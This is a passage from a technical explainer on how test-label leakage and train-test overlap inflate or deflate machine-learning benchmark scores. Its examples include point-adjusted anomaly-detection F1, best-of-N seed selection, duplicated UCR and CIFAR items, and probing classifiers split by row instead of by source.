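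*WOODS* (2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, still uses oracle selection. It splits the test domain in two, chooses the model on one half and reports its score on the other. For its real-world datasets, it has a more restricted version that holds out validation data from the training domains and queries the test domain once per training run.

Splitting the test domain removes the kind of luck that produced 0.62 from 80 useless layers, because the chosen layer is scored on items that weren't used to choose it. The score is then a fair estimate only for someone who has labelled data from the new domain, whereas domain generalisation concerns people who have none.

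*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) picks the hyperparameters with the highest test accuracy, compares the result with that of ordinary selection, and uses the difference as a measure of possible leakage. The measure is rough because it includes both the lucky fit to particular test items and the real advantage of choosing with relevant data instead of data from the wrong domain. The paper recommends testing on several domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

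### One hit counts as the whole anomaly

Test labels can also change a score after every choice has been made. The best-known case is in time-series anomaly detection, where a program monitors a stream of measurements, such as website traffic, and flags the time steps at which something is wrong. Anomalies usually last for many steps, and the labels mark each step.

Researchers commonly score such detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flagged. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

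Many papers first apply a step called point adjustment, which goes back to Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. If the detector flags at least one step inside a true anomaly, the scoring program treats every step of that anomaly as flagged. With ŷₜ as the detector's output at step t, the adjusted output is

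ŷ′ₜ = 1 if t lies in a true anomaly that contains at least one flagged step, and ŷ′ₜ = ŷₜ otherwise.

The program needs the labels to locate the start and end of the anomaly, so the predictions it compares with the labels already contain information from them.

In a series of 1,000 time steps with one anomaly of 100 steps, a detector that flags 5 per cent of all steps at random will flag, on average, 5 steps inside the anomaly and 45 outside. The chance that it misses the anomaly altogether is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

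| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5/50 = 0.10 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Point-adjusted | 100/145 = 0.69 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 0.82 |

The detector's F1 rises from 0.07 to 0.82, even though its alarms don't depend on the data. Precision rises along with recall because 95 steps that the detector never flagged now count as correct alarms and outnumber the 45 false ones. The effect depends on the length of the anomaly. The same detector would miss a 10-step anomaly about 60 per cent of the time.

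Using the test labels to choose the threshold inflates the score further. Suppose the detector gives every step a random score and the evaluator picks the threshold with the highest F1. Under point adjustment, that is the threshold at which the detector first flags a step in the anomaly. On average, only about nine normal steps score higher than the anomaly's top step, so F1 is about 0.96. This choice can also inflate plain F1, since the evaluator can always set the threshold low enough to flag every step, which gives 0.18 in this example.

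Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that the same thing happens on real benchmarks. Random scores reached an adjusted F1 between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the dataset, but a plain F1 between only 0.08 and 0.23. The adjusted figures were competitive with those of the best published detectors. Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series*, found that reported values varied considerably from paper to paper. One reason is that only some papers had used the adjustment.

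Point adjustment has lost much of its support, but some papers still use test labels to choose the threshold. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, call the adjusted score flawed, yet they define their own plain F1 as the maximum over all thresholds on the test set. Two other papers set the threshold without test labels. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) fixes it on validation data and then applies it to the test set. *RATFM* (2025), a detector paper that also avoids the adjusted score, sets it at the mean plus three standard deviations of the anomaly scores in the test data, which uses the test inputs but not their labels.

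### Is one alert enough?

Point adjustment can be defended on practical grounds for the business systems Xu and colleagues wrote about, where human operators deal with the anomalies. An operator who gets one alert during an outage will investigate, and doesn't need 99 more. On this view, plain F1 is the misleading score, because a detector that raises one prompt alert per outage and no false alerts would have a recall close to zero.

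The defence justifies the adjustment's effect on recall, but not its effect on precision. In the example, the operator receives about 50 alerts, of which 45 are false, and would soon stop checking them, however high the F1. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, compare twenty metrics and suggest using the composite F-score instead when a single warning is enough. It calculates recall over anomalies and precision over time steps. The random detector then has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.18, the same as it would get by flagging everything.

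Operators may also care about things that neither score measures. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) assume that somebody must investigate each separate alarm, so a detector that switches on and off during one anomaly is worse than one that stays on. They list nine properties that a metric should have under such assumptions, including higher scores for earlier alarms and for fewer false ones. None of the 37 existing metrics they analysed had all nine, and they propose two new ones that do. Anyone who doubts that repeated alarms create extra work has less reason to adopt them.

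### The replacements, and the best of N runs

Kim and colleagues proposed a milder adjustment, PA%K, which marks a whole anomaly as detected only if the detector has flagged more than K per cent of it. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment and K = 100 gives plain F1. In the example the random detector flags 5 per cent of the anomaly, so with K = 20 its F1 would normally stay at 0.07.

Later replacements include Affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly. Others avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them, with either the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, or the precision-recall curve. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are versions of these that also tolerate small timing errors.

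Most of the evidence that the replacement metrics withstand random detectors came from the people who proposed them. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang et al., 2025) groups metrics by their robustness to random scores, but mainly based on each metric's design. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026), who had proposed none of the replacements, tried to make them fail on real data.

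Lyu built detectors with no skill, such as pure noise, a random walk and a single spike at a random place, and gave them 41 attempts on each series. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each, typically covering 0.34 per cent of the steps. Lyu called a metric inflated on a series if the best of N unskilled attempts reached 90 per cent of the top score among six real detectors. The table gives the share of series on which each metric was inflated.

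| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the replacements for point adjustment worked reasonably well when the unskilled detector had one attempt, but some failed badly when it could report the best of several. At 41 attempts, affiliation-F1 did worse than point adjustment itself, which gave inflated scores on about 76 per cent of the series.

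This is the same calculation as for the 80 layers, with random attempts in place of layers. The more AUROC varies between attempts, the higher the best of N can be. A random walk changes slowly, so the scores it gives to the steps of a short anomaly tend to be all high or all low. A few attempts are therefore enough to find a walk that is high during the anomaly, and its AUROC can easily be 0.9.

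Precision stays low even for such a lucky walk. In a series of 30,000 steps, 100 of them anomalous, an AUROC of 0.9 means that about a tenth of the normal steps, or 3,000, score higher than a typical anomalous step, so precision around that point is about 3 per cent. Affiliation-F1 fails for another reason. An alarm can miss by several times the anomaly's length and still earn most of the credit, so even a single random attempt has a median score of 0.68.

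The results varied across five further benchmarks. With one attempt, no replacement metric was inflated on more than about an eighth of the series in any of them. On SMD, a server dataset where the real detectors scored highest, even 41 attempts caused little inflation. On NAB, a mixed collection, 41 attempts inflated VUS-PR on 25 per cent of the series, so the precision-based metrics are safer but can still be inflated. One of them, range-AUC-PR, failed on the main test too, but only because the real detectors also scored poorly on it.

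Lyu recommends that researchers disclose N, the number of runs behind a reported score, and prefer metrics based on the precision-recall curve. Disclosing N is sound advice whatever the metric. It is less clear how much picking the best random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, has distorted published scores. Lyu describes the practice as common in machine learning but didn't measure how often researchers do it. Lyu also argues that a partly skilled detector would gain at least as much from picking seeds as pure noise does. That seems doubtful, because runs of a trained detector tend to resemble one another and a good detector has less room to improve.

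### When the answer may be used

Researchers sometimes have good reason to use the true labels to select among a model's outputs. Suppose a language model writes five programs for each task and a selector has to pick one. The selector can succeed only when at least one program is correct, and researchers need the labels to measure how often that happens. This figure is an oracle ceiling, the score that a perfect selector would reach with the same candidates.

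In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) measured this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. Always taking the first program solved 72.33 per cent of the tasks. A selector that ran the public tests supplied with each task reached 80.47 per cent, and the ceiling for any selector was 84.07 per cent. Running the public tests therefore gained about 8 of the 12 possible points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ceiling was only three points above the starting score, so an elaborate selector would hardly be worth building there. Hu marks the ceiling in the results as not deployable and uses it only for auditing.

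A ceiling is weak evidence of what the model knows. Random guessing on four-option questions will produce at least one right answer in five independent guesses 76 per cent of the time. The ceiling also applies only to procedures that choose from the same pool of candidates. A program that repairs a faulty candidate can exceed it.

The true answer can also be used to check the test itself. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions for testing systems that search a company's documents. To check whether a question is sound, it gives a language model the passages that are supposed to contain the answer. If the model can't answer from them, the question or the passages may be at fault, and the failure shouldn't count against a search system. *CoverSynth* also removes passages one at a time to see whether each is needed, and substitutes misleading passages to see whether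 the question can be answered without the right ones. These figures describe the questions and don't count toward any search system's score.

A score is a result only if somebody could obtain the same predictions without the test labels, as when every choice was fixed before the final comparison. If a test label helped to choose the layer, the threshold, the run or the candidate, the score is at best a ceiling. The author should call it a ceiling wherever it appears and print the score of a label-free procedure next to it. Comparing one method's ceiling with another method's result is unfair, even if both are clearly identified.

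Under this rule, the best useless layer's score of 0.62 is a correct ceiling for those 80 layers on those 100 items, but it doesn't predict the score on the next 100. The 20-query selection in domain generalisation doesn't give a strict ceiling. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that its scores can be too low, because the query limit leaves many settings untried, as well as too high. Point-adjusted F1 uses the true start and end of every anomaly, and counts the whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any part of it. An author can report it as a result only for a system that has those true boundaries when it is used.

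## How do the same inputs end up in training and test data?

The usual way to split a dataset is to shuffle its rows and put, say, 80 per cent in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. No row can then be in both sets, but two rows may hold the same input or come from the same patient, and shuffling can put one in each set. A team can create this overlap without looking at a test label.

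### Copies that exist before the split

Some sources already contain duplicates. A clinic may enter a visit twice, or a web crawler may save one page from two addresses. Chance then decides where each copy goes. If a record occurs k times and each copy goes to the training set with probability p, a copy in the test set has at least one twin in training with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

If a random split assigns each copy of a record to the training set independently with probability 0.8, a test record that occurs twice in the data has an 80 per cent chance of also being in the training set. For a test record that occurs four times, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

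Teams also create duplicates through oversampling. When few patients in a dataset have the disease of interest, teams often repeat those patients' records until the classes are balanced. This causes no leakage if the team splits the data first and oversamples only the training part. If it oversamples before splitting, copies of the same records end up in both the training and test data, and they all come from patients with the disease being studied.

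Overlap can also arise between two datasets that each keep their own training and test data separate. Developers often build a new dataset by extending an old one, and someone later trains a model on one and tests it on the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found that 68.4 per cent of the test samples in one dataset of rated image captions also appear in the training set of a later one.

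### Small input spaces

If there are few possible inputs, random sampling will repeat them without any copying. Suppose a script generates questions that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such questions. If the script draws 5,000 of them at random for training, with repeats allowed, the chance that a new test question is already among them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

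Real inputs are rarely equally likely, and the common ones repeat more often than they would if all were. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, found 208 repeats among the 7,711 test series of ElectricDevices, a dataset of electricity use. Most of the repeated series are days with only two values, on and off, so two unrelated households could easily produce the same one.

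These repeats belong in the test, like a search engine's repeated queries, if the claim is about new samples from the same distribution. But the score is then a poor measure of whether the model can add two numbers it has never seen together, since a program that stored its training questions and got everything else wrong would still score 39 per cent.

### Rows that share a source

Records can be related even when no two are identical. A group is a set of records that must stay on one side of the split because they share a source, such as a person, document or episode. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) gives an example from research on hallucination detectors. The dataset ScientistQA has several questions about each scientist, so an ordinary 80/20 split puts questions about the same person on both sides, although no row occurs twice. A probing classifier could then learn that the model usually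 answers correctly about a particular physicist, which would not help with people who are not in the training data.

The overlap is often almost complete, because a few rows per group are enough to cause it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses reasoning traces, a model's written attempts at a problem. When the researchers assigned 70 per cent of the traces to training and 30 per cent to validation, 97.6 per cent of the validation traces shared a problem with at least one training trace. The formula for copies gives 97.3 per cent with only four traces per problem. The researchers made this split for comparison, and their main split keeps all traces of a problem together. With the smaller of their two models, one difference they measured between two kinds of case was 0.085 when they split by trace and 0.037 when they split by problem.

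*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that its earlier versions had inflated results, partly because the author built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random. Rows from the same item could therefore end up in both the training and test data.

### The UCR time-series archive

The UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive is the standard benchmark for programs that classify time series of a single variable. Its 128 datasets include heartbeats, hand gestures and the outlines of leaves. Each dataset comes already split into training and test sets, so everyone who uses the archive gets the same overlap between them.

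Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 datasets to their sources. AI agents drafted the records from the original publications and data files, other agents checked them, and the researchers decided the disputed cases. They classified a test set as dependent on the training set if both contained an identical series, or if both contained data from the same unit, such as a patient or recording, when a deployed model would face new ones.

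| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Dependent: at least one identical series on both sides | 17 |
| Dependent: a shared source, but no identical series | 24 |
| Too little information to check | 65 |
| Different days or periods of the same ongoing process | 7 |
| Separate sources | 7 |
| Artificially generated data, which this check does not cover | 8 |

The paper adds the 41 dependent datasets to the 65 that nobody can check, which gives 106 of 128, or 82.8 per cent. This total may overstate the problem, because there is no evidence of a fault in the 65. In the Meat dataset, for example, the original researchers measured each of 60 samples twice, and no record shows whether both measurements of a sample went into the same set, training or test. The 41 are therefore a lower bound on the number of dependent datasets.

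The 17 datasets also differ greatly in how many test series they repeat. In PowerCons, which contains records of electricity consumption, 67 of the 180 test series also occur in the training set. In MedicalImages, only one of 760 does. Only five of the 17 datasets have repeats in more than 5 per cent of their test series, and two of those five, Worms and WormsTwoClass, use the same recordings with different labels. Another of the five, InsectEPGSmallTrain, has the same test set as InsectEPGRegularTrain. Fifteen of the 249 test series occur in the smaller training set and none in the regular one, so the smaller training set must have introduced the repeats.

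For the 24 datasets with shared sources, the right split depends on the task. In SemgHandMovementCh2, the task is to identify which of several grasps a person is making from the electrical activity of their muscles. All five people are in both the training and test data, so the score doesn't measure how well a classifier would do on a sixth person. In SemgHandSubjectCh2, the task is to identify which of the five people made the grasp. The same people have to be in both sets, but each took part in only one recording session, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the position of the electrodes that day.

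The pig datasets have the same problem. The original study recorded pigs' blood and airway pressure to detect bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs a recording came from. It uses the first part of each recording for training and a later part for testing. Wafer contains sensor readings from the manufacture of silicon wafers. The archive treats the six readings of each wafer as separate cases, and every training case has another reading of the same wafer in the test set. Yoga consists of outlines from film frames. No frame occurs twice, but each training frame has a near-duplicate in the test set. The median distance between these pairs is 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs.

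Some of these verdicts depend on how Swelam and colleagues assume the classifier will be used. GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2 contain gestures by the same four people wearing a smartwatch. In Z1, the training and test data come from different occasions, but both include all four people. In Z2, the training data come from two people and the test data from the other two. Swelam and colleagues count Z1 as dependent because they assume the classifier will be used on new wearers. If each owner trained the watch before using it, Z1 would be the better test.

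To measure the effect of the identical series, they trained MiniRocket, a fast time-series classifier, on the original training sets and again after removing the duplicates. Accuracy was lower without the duplicates on several datasets. They also compared MiniRocket's accuracy on the repeated test series with its accuracy on the rest. The last column of the table is the average of these two accuracies, weighted by the number of series in each group.

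| Dataset | Repeated test series | Accuracy on repeated series | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 0.992 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 1.000 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| Strawberry | 1 of 370 | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.983 |

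The repeats change the overall accuracy by their share of the test set times the gap between accuracy on the repeated series and accuracy on the rest. PowerCons has the largest share of repeats, but they add only 0.003 to its accuracy, compared with 0.044 in Crop, because MiniRocket makes almost no errors on the other PowerCons series either. Swelam and colleagues call the gap large, which is true of Crop and Worms but not of PowerCons. The gap may also be partly due to the repeated series being easier, since simple shapes are more likely to recur. Retraining without the duplicates is a better test because it compares accuracy on the same test series with and without the duplicates in training.

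In ElectricDevices and Strawberry, repeated series can lower accuracy rather than raise it, because some identical series have different labels. ElectricDevices has 54 groups of such series. Two different appliances that stay off all day look the same, so a classifier that has learned the label of one will be wrong about the other.

### Probing classifiers have two boundaries to keep

A probing classifier's test items can overlap with the probe's own training items or with the training data of the model under study. The researcher fully controls the split between the probe's training and test items. But the model's training data was fixed when the model was trained, and for a large language model the researcher often can't check whether it contains the test items.

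Test questions can overlap with the probe's training data, which lets the probe recall their labels. They can also overlap with the language model's training data, which can change the activations, since a model may process a question it was trained on differently from a new one. Suppose the questions used to build a hallucination detector all come from an old benchmark, and the model was trained on some of them. The detector may learn to identify questions from the model's training data, because the model tends to answer those correctly. Keeping the detector's training and test questions separate wouldn't reveal this, because questions the model was trained on would be equally common in both sets. The detector might then fail on questions that are new to the model.

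Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, trained their model and their probe on different sequences, but did not split the probe's own training and test data by sequence. Their model represents each step of a time series by a state of 128 numbers. They trained it on 6,000 simulated sequences and took the probe's data from 2,000 others, which they also used to choose which version of the model to keep. They cut each of the 2,000 sequences into four windows of 200 steps and assigned 80 per cent of the windows to the probe's training set. If they assigned the windows at random, more than 99 per cent of the test windows had at least one other window from the same sequence in the training set.

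The probe predicted a hidden coordinate of the simulation from the state, and explained 91 per cent of the coordinate's variation in one run and 88 per cent in another. Han and Qu call these figures optimistic and don't offer them as evidence about new sequences. The inflation is probably small, because a linear probe with 128 weights can't store the details of 2,000 sequences. Measuring it would require splitting the data by sequence, so that no sequence appears in both training and test data.

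Even extensive overlap doesn't prove that a score is wrong. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes checks for probing studies, audits a published probe. Of the probe's 685 positive test examples, 194 also appeared word for word in the training set, and 676 of all 1,370 test examples came from a pair whose other member was in the training set. Neither kind of overlap explained the probe's accuracy.

### A probe tested on its training questions

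A flexible probe trained on few questions is at much greater risk. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, modified a 27-billion-parameter language model so that it can run each token through its layers up to four times. The extra passes correct some answers and make others wrong. Aviss trained a probe to read the model's state at the first token of a reply and predict whether another pass per token would turn a right answer into a wrong one, in which case the model should halt.

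The training data consisted of 357 time steps from 121 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Only 68 of these steps, from 48 questions, had the label "halt". The probe correctly identified all 68, but with 53,781 parameters, or about 150 per time step, it could easily have memorised the questions.

With the probe choosing the number of passes, the model answered 117 of the benchmark's 198 questions correctly, or 59.09 per cent, up from 51.01 per cent with one pass. But the probe was trained on the 121 questions that the model had answered correctly at some depth in Aviss's main test. The model had answered the other 77 wrongly at every depth tested, so they could hardly add to the total, and all 117 correct answers came from the probe's training questions. The 59.09 per cent score therefore doesn't show how well the probe would choose on new questions.

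Aviss tested for memorisation by removing each of the 48 "halt" questions in turn, with all its time steps, and training a new probe on the rest. The new probes classified 29 of the 48 held-out questions correctly, or 60 per cent. Aviss compared this with 37.3 per cent, the share of all time steps on which the original probe predicted "halt". If the true rate were 37.3 per cent, the probability of 29 or more correct classifications would be about 0.001, so Aviss concluded that the probe had learned something general.

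That may be right, but 37.3 per cent is a doubtful baseline. It comes from testing a probe on its own training data, where having been fitted to the labels helps it avoid false alarms. Aviss held out only questions with a "halt" label, so nobody knows how often a retrained probe would predict "halt" for a new question that doesn't need it. If it did so half the time, 29 out of 48 would be unremarkable.

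Aviss also reports 81 per cent on held-out questions for a simpler probe that reads only 107 of the 5,376 numbers in the model's state. But Aviss found those 107 by pruning a probe trained on all the questions, so each held-out question had already influenced the choice. Ambroise and McLachlan found the same error in the selection of genes.

### When overlap lowers the score

In these cases, a repeated or related item usually has the same label in training as in the test. If the labels are opposite, what the probe learned from the training item makes it wrong about the test item.

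*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found overlap between the training and test data of probing classifiers trained to detect conflicts between a text and a language model's own knowledge. The training data came from NQ-Swap, which stores its examples in pairs. One passage in each pair contains the true answer to a question and is labeled "no conflict". The other is almost identical, but it has a different name or date in place of the answer and is labeled "conflict".

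When Yen split the data by row, accuracy on the held-out rows was 0.244 at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Splitting by example, which keeps both versions on the same side, gave 0.56. Accuracy can fall below 0.5 if, for example, a program gives each test row the label of the most similar training row. With 80 per cent of the rows in training, about 80 per cent of the test rows have their partner there, and the program gets all of these wrong because the partner has the opposite label. If it gets half of the others right, its accuracy is 0.10.

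A score as low as 0.244 is an obvious sign of a fault, but the same fault could lower an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.6, which would look plausible. It also makes comparisons between layers unreliable. It probably lowers accuracy most at layers where the activations mainly reflect the wording, because the two versions look most alike there. When both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split, the best layer reached an accuracy of about 0.88. Yen concludes that accuracy under a split by row should not be used to choose a layer.

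Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, used probes on a model's activations to identify which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. Splitting the data by row, so that one reply in a pair could be in the training data and the other in the test data, raised one score and lowered another. The score that fell came from a probe that judged each reply separately. The two replies in a pair share the whole preceding conversation but have opposite labels, and this probe was right only 21.75 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent when Kirin kept the pairs together.

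The other probe read the difference d between the activations for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, d and its mirror image −d, with opposite labels. Reversing the input of a linear probe with weights w reverses its score:

w · (−d) = −(w · d).

A probe that learned the right answer for d in training therefore also had the right answer for −d in the test. Its accuracy was 84.5 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent in the corrected evaluation.

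Kirin first took the gap between 84.5 and 21.75 per cent as evidence that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. In the corrected evaluation, the probe trained on single replies picked the preferred reply in 60.8 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the probe trained on differences. Kirin has withdrawn the original evidence and considers the question open.

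## How much does leakage change a score?

Inflation is the score with the leak minus the score of the same procedure without it. For a score that averages over test items, such as accuracy, the inflation from test items repeated in training depends on their share of the test set and on how much the repetition raises the average score on those items.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Let d be the share of test items with a copy in the training data. Let a be the model's accuracy on those items, and c the accuracy that the same procedure would reach on them after training without the copies. If the copies don't change the accuracy r on the other items, the two scores are

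with the leak: (1 − d)r + da
without it: (1 − d)r + dc,

and subtracting one from the other gives

inflation = d(a − c).

Suppose 20 per cent of the test items have copies in the training data, and a model trained without those copies would score 0.70 on both the duplicated items and the rest. If training on the copies raises accuracy on the duplicated items to 0.95, the reported score is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75, which is inflated by 0.05.

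The quantity c is hard to measure because doing so requires a second model trained without the copies. As with the UCR archive, accuracy on the other items is a poor substitute if the repeated items are easier. If a clean model would score 0.90 on the repeated items and 0.65 on the others, its overall score is still 0.70. The copies then add only 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.01, but comparing the repeated items with the others would suggest 0.06.

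Accuracy on duplicated test items can't exceed 1, so duplicates can inflate overall accuracy by at most d(1 − c), where d is the share of test items that are duplicates and c is the accuracy on clean items. With 20 per cent duplicates, the limit is 0.06 for a clean accuracy of 0.70 and 0.004 for a clean accuracy of 0.98. The formula doesn't apply exactly to AUROC or other scores that compare items with one another.

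### Duplicates in older benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes, that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, paired each test image with the most similar training image and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found duplicates in the training set for 3.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10 per cent of the CIFAR-100 ones. Most were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph with shifted colours. ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified 5.3 per cent of the full CIFAR-10 test set but none of the duplicates. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 26.1 per cent of the full test set and 2.9 per cent of the duplicates.

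Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. Across six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100, and only two changed places on CIFAR-10.

Part of the rise in error on CIFAR-100 probably has nothing to do with leakage, because the replacement images were apparently harder than average. ResNet-110's error rose by 3.2 points, but the formula gives only about 2.3 if the model's accuracy on images without a duplicate in the training set is used for c. The published figures imply that it misclassified about 38 per cent of the replacement images, compared with 28 per cent of the images without duplicates.

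Duplicates also explain little of a larger drop on CIFAR-10. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, on which the accuracy of common networks fell from about 93 per cent to about 85. They used a broader definition of near-duplicate and counted about 800 in the old test set, or 8 per cent. Most classifiers got 99 to 100 per cent of these right. Without them, a score of 0.93 becomes (0.93 − 0.08 × 1.00)/0.92 = 0.924, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The follow-up paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), gives the same figure. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slight differences between the old and new images.

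Overlap mattered much more in question answering. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) studied three datasets with no exact duplicate questions. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each and found that 28 to 34 per cent had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most paraphrases differed by only a word or two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of the datasets, Natural Questions, where the overlap was 32.5 per cent.

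| System | All questions | Question has a paraphrase in training | Only the answer occurs in training | Neither occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which looks up Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART, which answers from its own parameters | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better than a program that only copies training answers. If both models would otherwise have done as well on the paraphrased questions as on the rest, the overlap added about 20 points to BART's score and about 10 to FiD's. These are rough upper estimates, because questions that people ask repeatedly may also be easier.

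### Five leaks under the same conditions

None of these comparisons has a clean model for the same test items. Sharma provided one by running every procedure twice on the same split, once with a leak and once without. The benchmark used six public datasets and two synthetic ones, three learning methods, five random splits and five kinds of leak, for a total of 600 paired comparisons. The table gives the mean inflation in AUROC points, where one point is 0.01.

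| Leak | What the leaking run did | Mean inflation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | Replaced categories with average labels that included test labels | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection | Chose the inputs using all rows and their labels | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Duplicates | Added copies of 20% of the test items, with labels, to the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
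| Scaling | Standardised the inputs using all rows, without labels | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Missing values | Filled gaps with medians from all rows, without labels | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The three leaks that used test labels raised the score, and the two that used only test inputs barely changed it. Sharma warns that preparation without labels is not always safe, since other work has shown that it can bias a score in either direction.

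The sizes of these effects also depend on the settings Sharma chose. For feature selection, the benchmark added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each dataset, which gave the selection step many chances to find a meaningless pattern. Changing the amount of noise or the share of duplicates could reorder the first three leaks.

The results for duplicates show the limit set by c. Duplicates added between 2.6 and 4.8 points on the three datasets where clean models had an AUROC below 0.85, but less than 0.8 points on the other five, where clean models were already above 0.95. Image classifiers show the same ceiling effect. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 98.04 per cent for a network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Leaving out the 137 test images that also occur in ImageNet lowered the accuracy to 98.02 per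 cent.

### Target encoding and the size of a category

Most learning methods need numbers, so categories such as postcodes must be converted. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its rows. If 30 per cent of the customers in a postcode cancelled their contracts, every customer there gets the value 0.3. In a clean evaluation, that average comes only from training rows.

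Suppose instead that somebody computes the averages before splitting the data. For a test row with label yᵢ in a category of c rows (c now being a count), the encoded value is

xᵢ = (yᵢ + the sum of the other c − 1 labels)/c.

Changing yᵢ from 0 to 1 raises xᵢ by 1/c, where c is the number of rows in the category. The change is 0.5 in a category of two rows and 0.02 in a category of fifty. In a category with a single row, xᵢ equals the label yᵢ.

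Sharma tested this with a category column assigned at random, so it carried no real information about the label. For logistic regression, a simple linear method, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five and 1.24 with ten. This decline is close to the expected 1/c. The inflation then fell more slowly, to 0.84 points with twenty rows and 0.61 with fifty, so large categories reduce the leak but don't remove it.

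Sharma's main figure comes from categories of about five rows each, but real datasets give a similar result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) deliberately made the same mistake on 1,208 datasets that already had categories and found that it inflated AUROC by an average of 2.1 points. Converting categories to integer codes without using labels had almost no effect.

Labels can also leak within the training data. *CatBoost* (2017), which introduced a learning method designed to avoid this, gives the example of a column where every category occurs once and is replaced by its average label. If each training row's own label is included in its average, the column reproduces the training labels perfectly but doesn't help predict the labels of new rows. A model that relies on the column will do badly on a clean test. The leak inflates the test score only if the test rows' labels are also included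 in their averages.

### Why random forests gain most from duplicates

In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests, 1.35 for nearest-neighbour classifiers and 0.65 for logistic regression. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs. Each tree trains on N rows drawn at random from the N training rows, with repeats allowed. The probability that a particular row is in a tree's sample is

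1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 0.632,

the share that *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021) also gives. A tree that keeps splitting until each final group has only one label will classify every row in its sample correctly, apart from identical inputs with conflicting labels. If a test item has a copy in the training data, about 63 per cent of the trees therefore give it the right label whatever the other trees do, which is usually a majority. *Implementation of the Random Forest Method for the Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescope* (2007), on classifying signals from a gamma-ray telescope, describes such a forest as having learned its training events "by heart".

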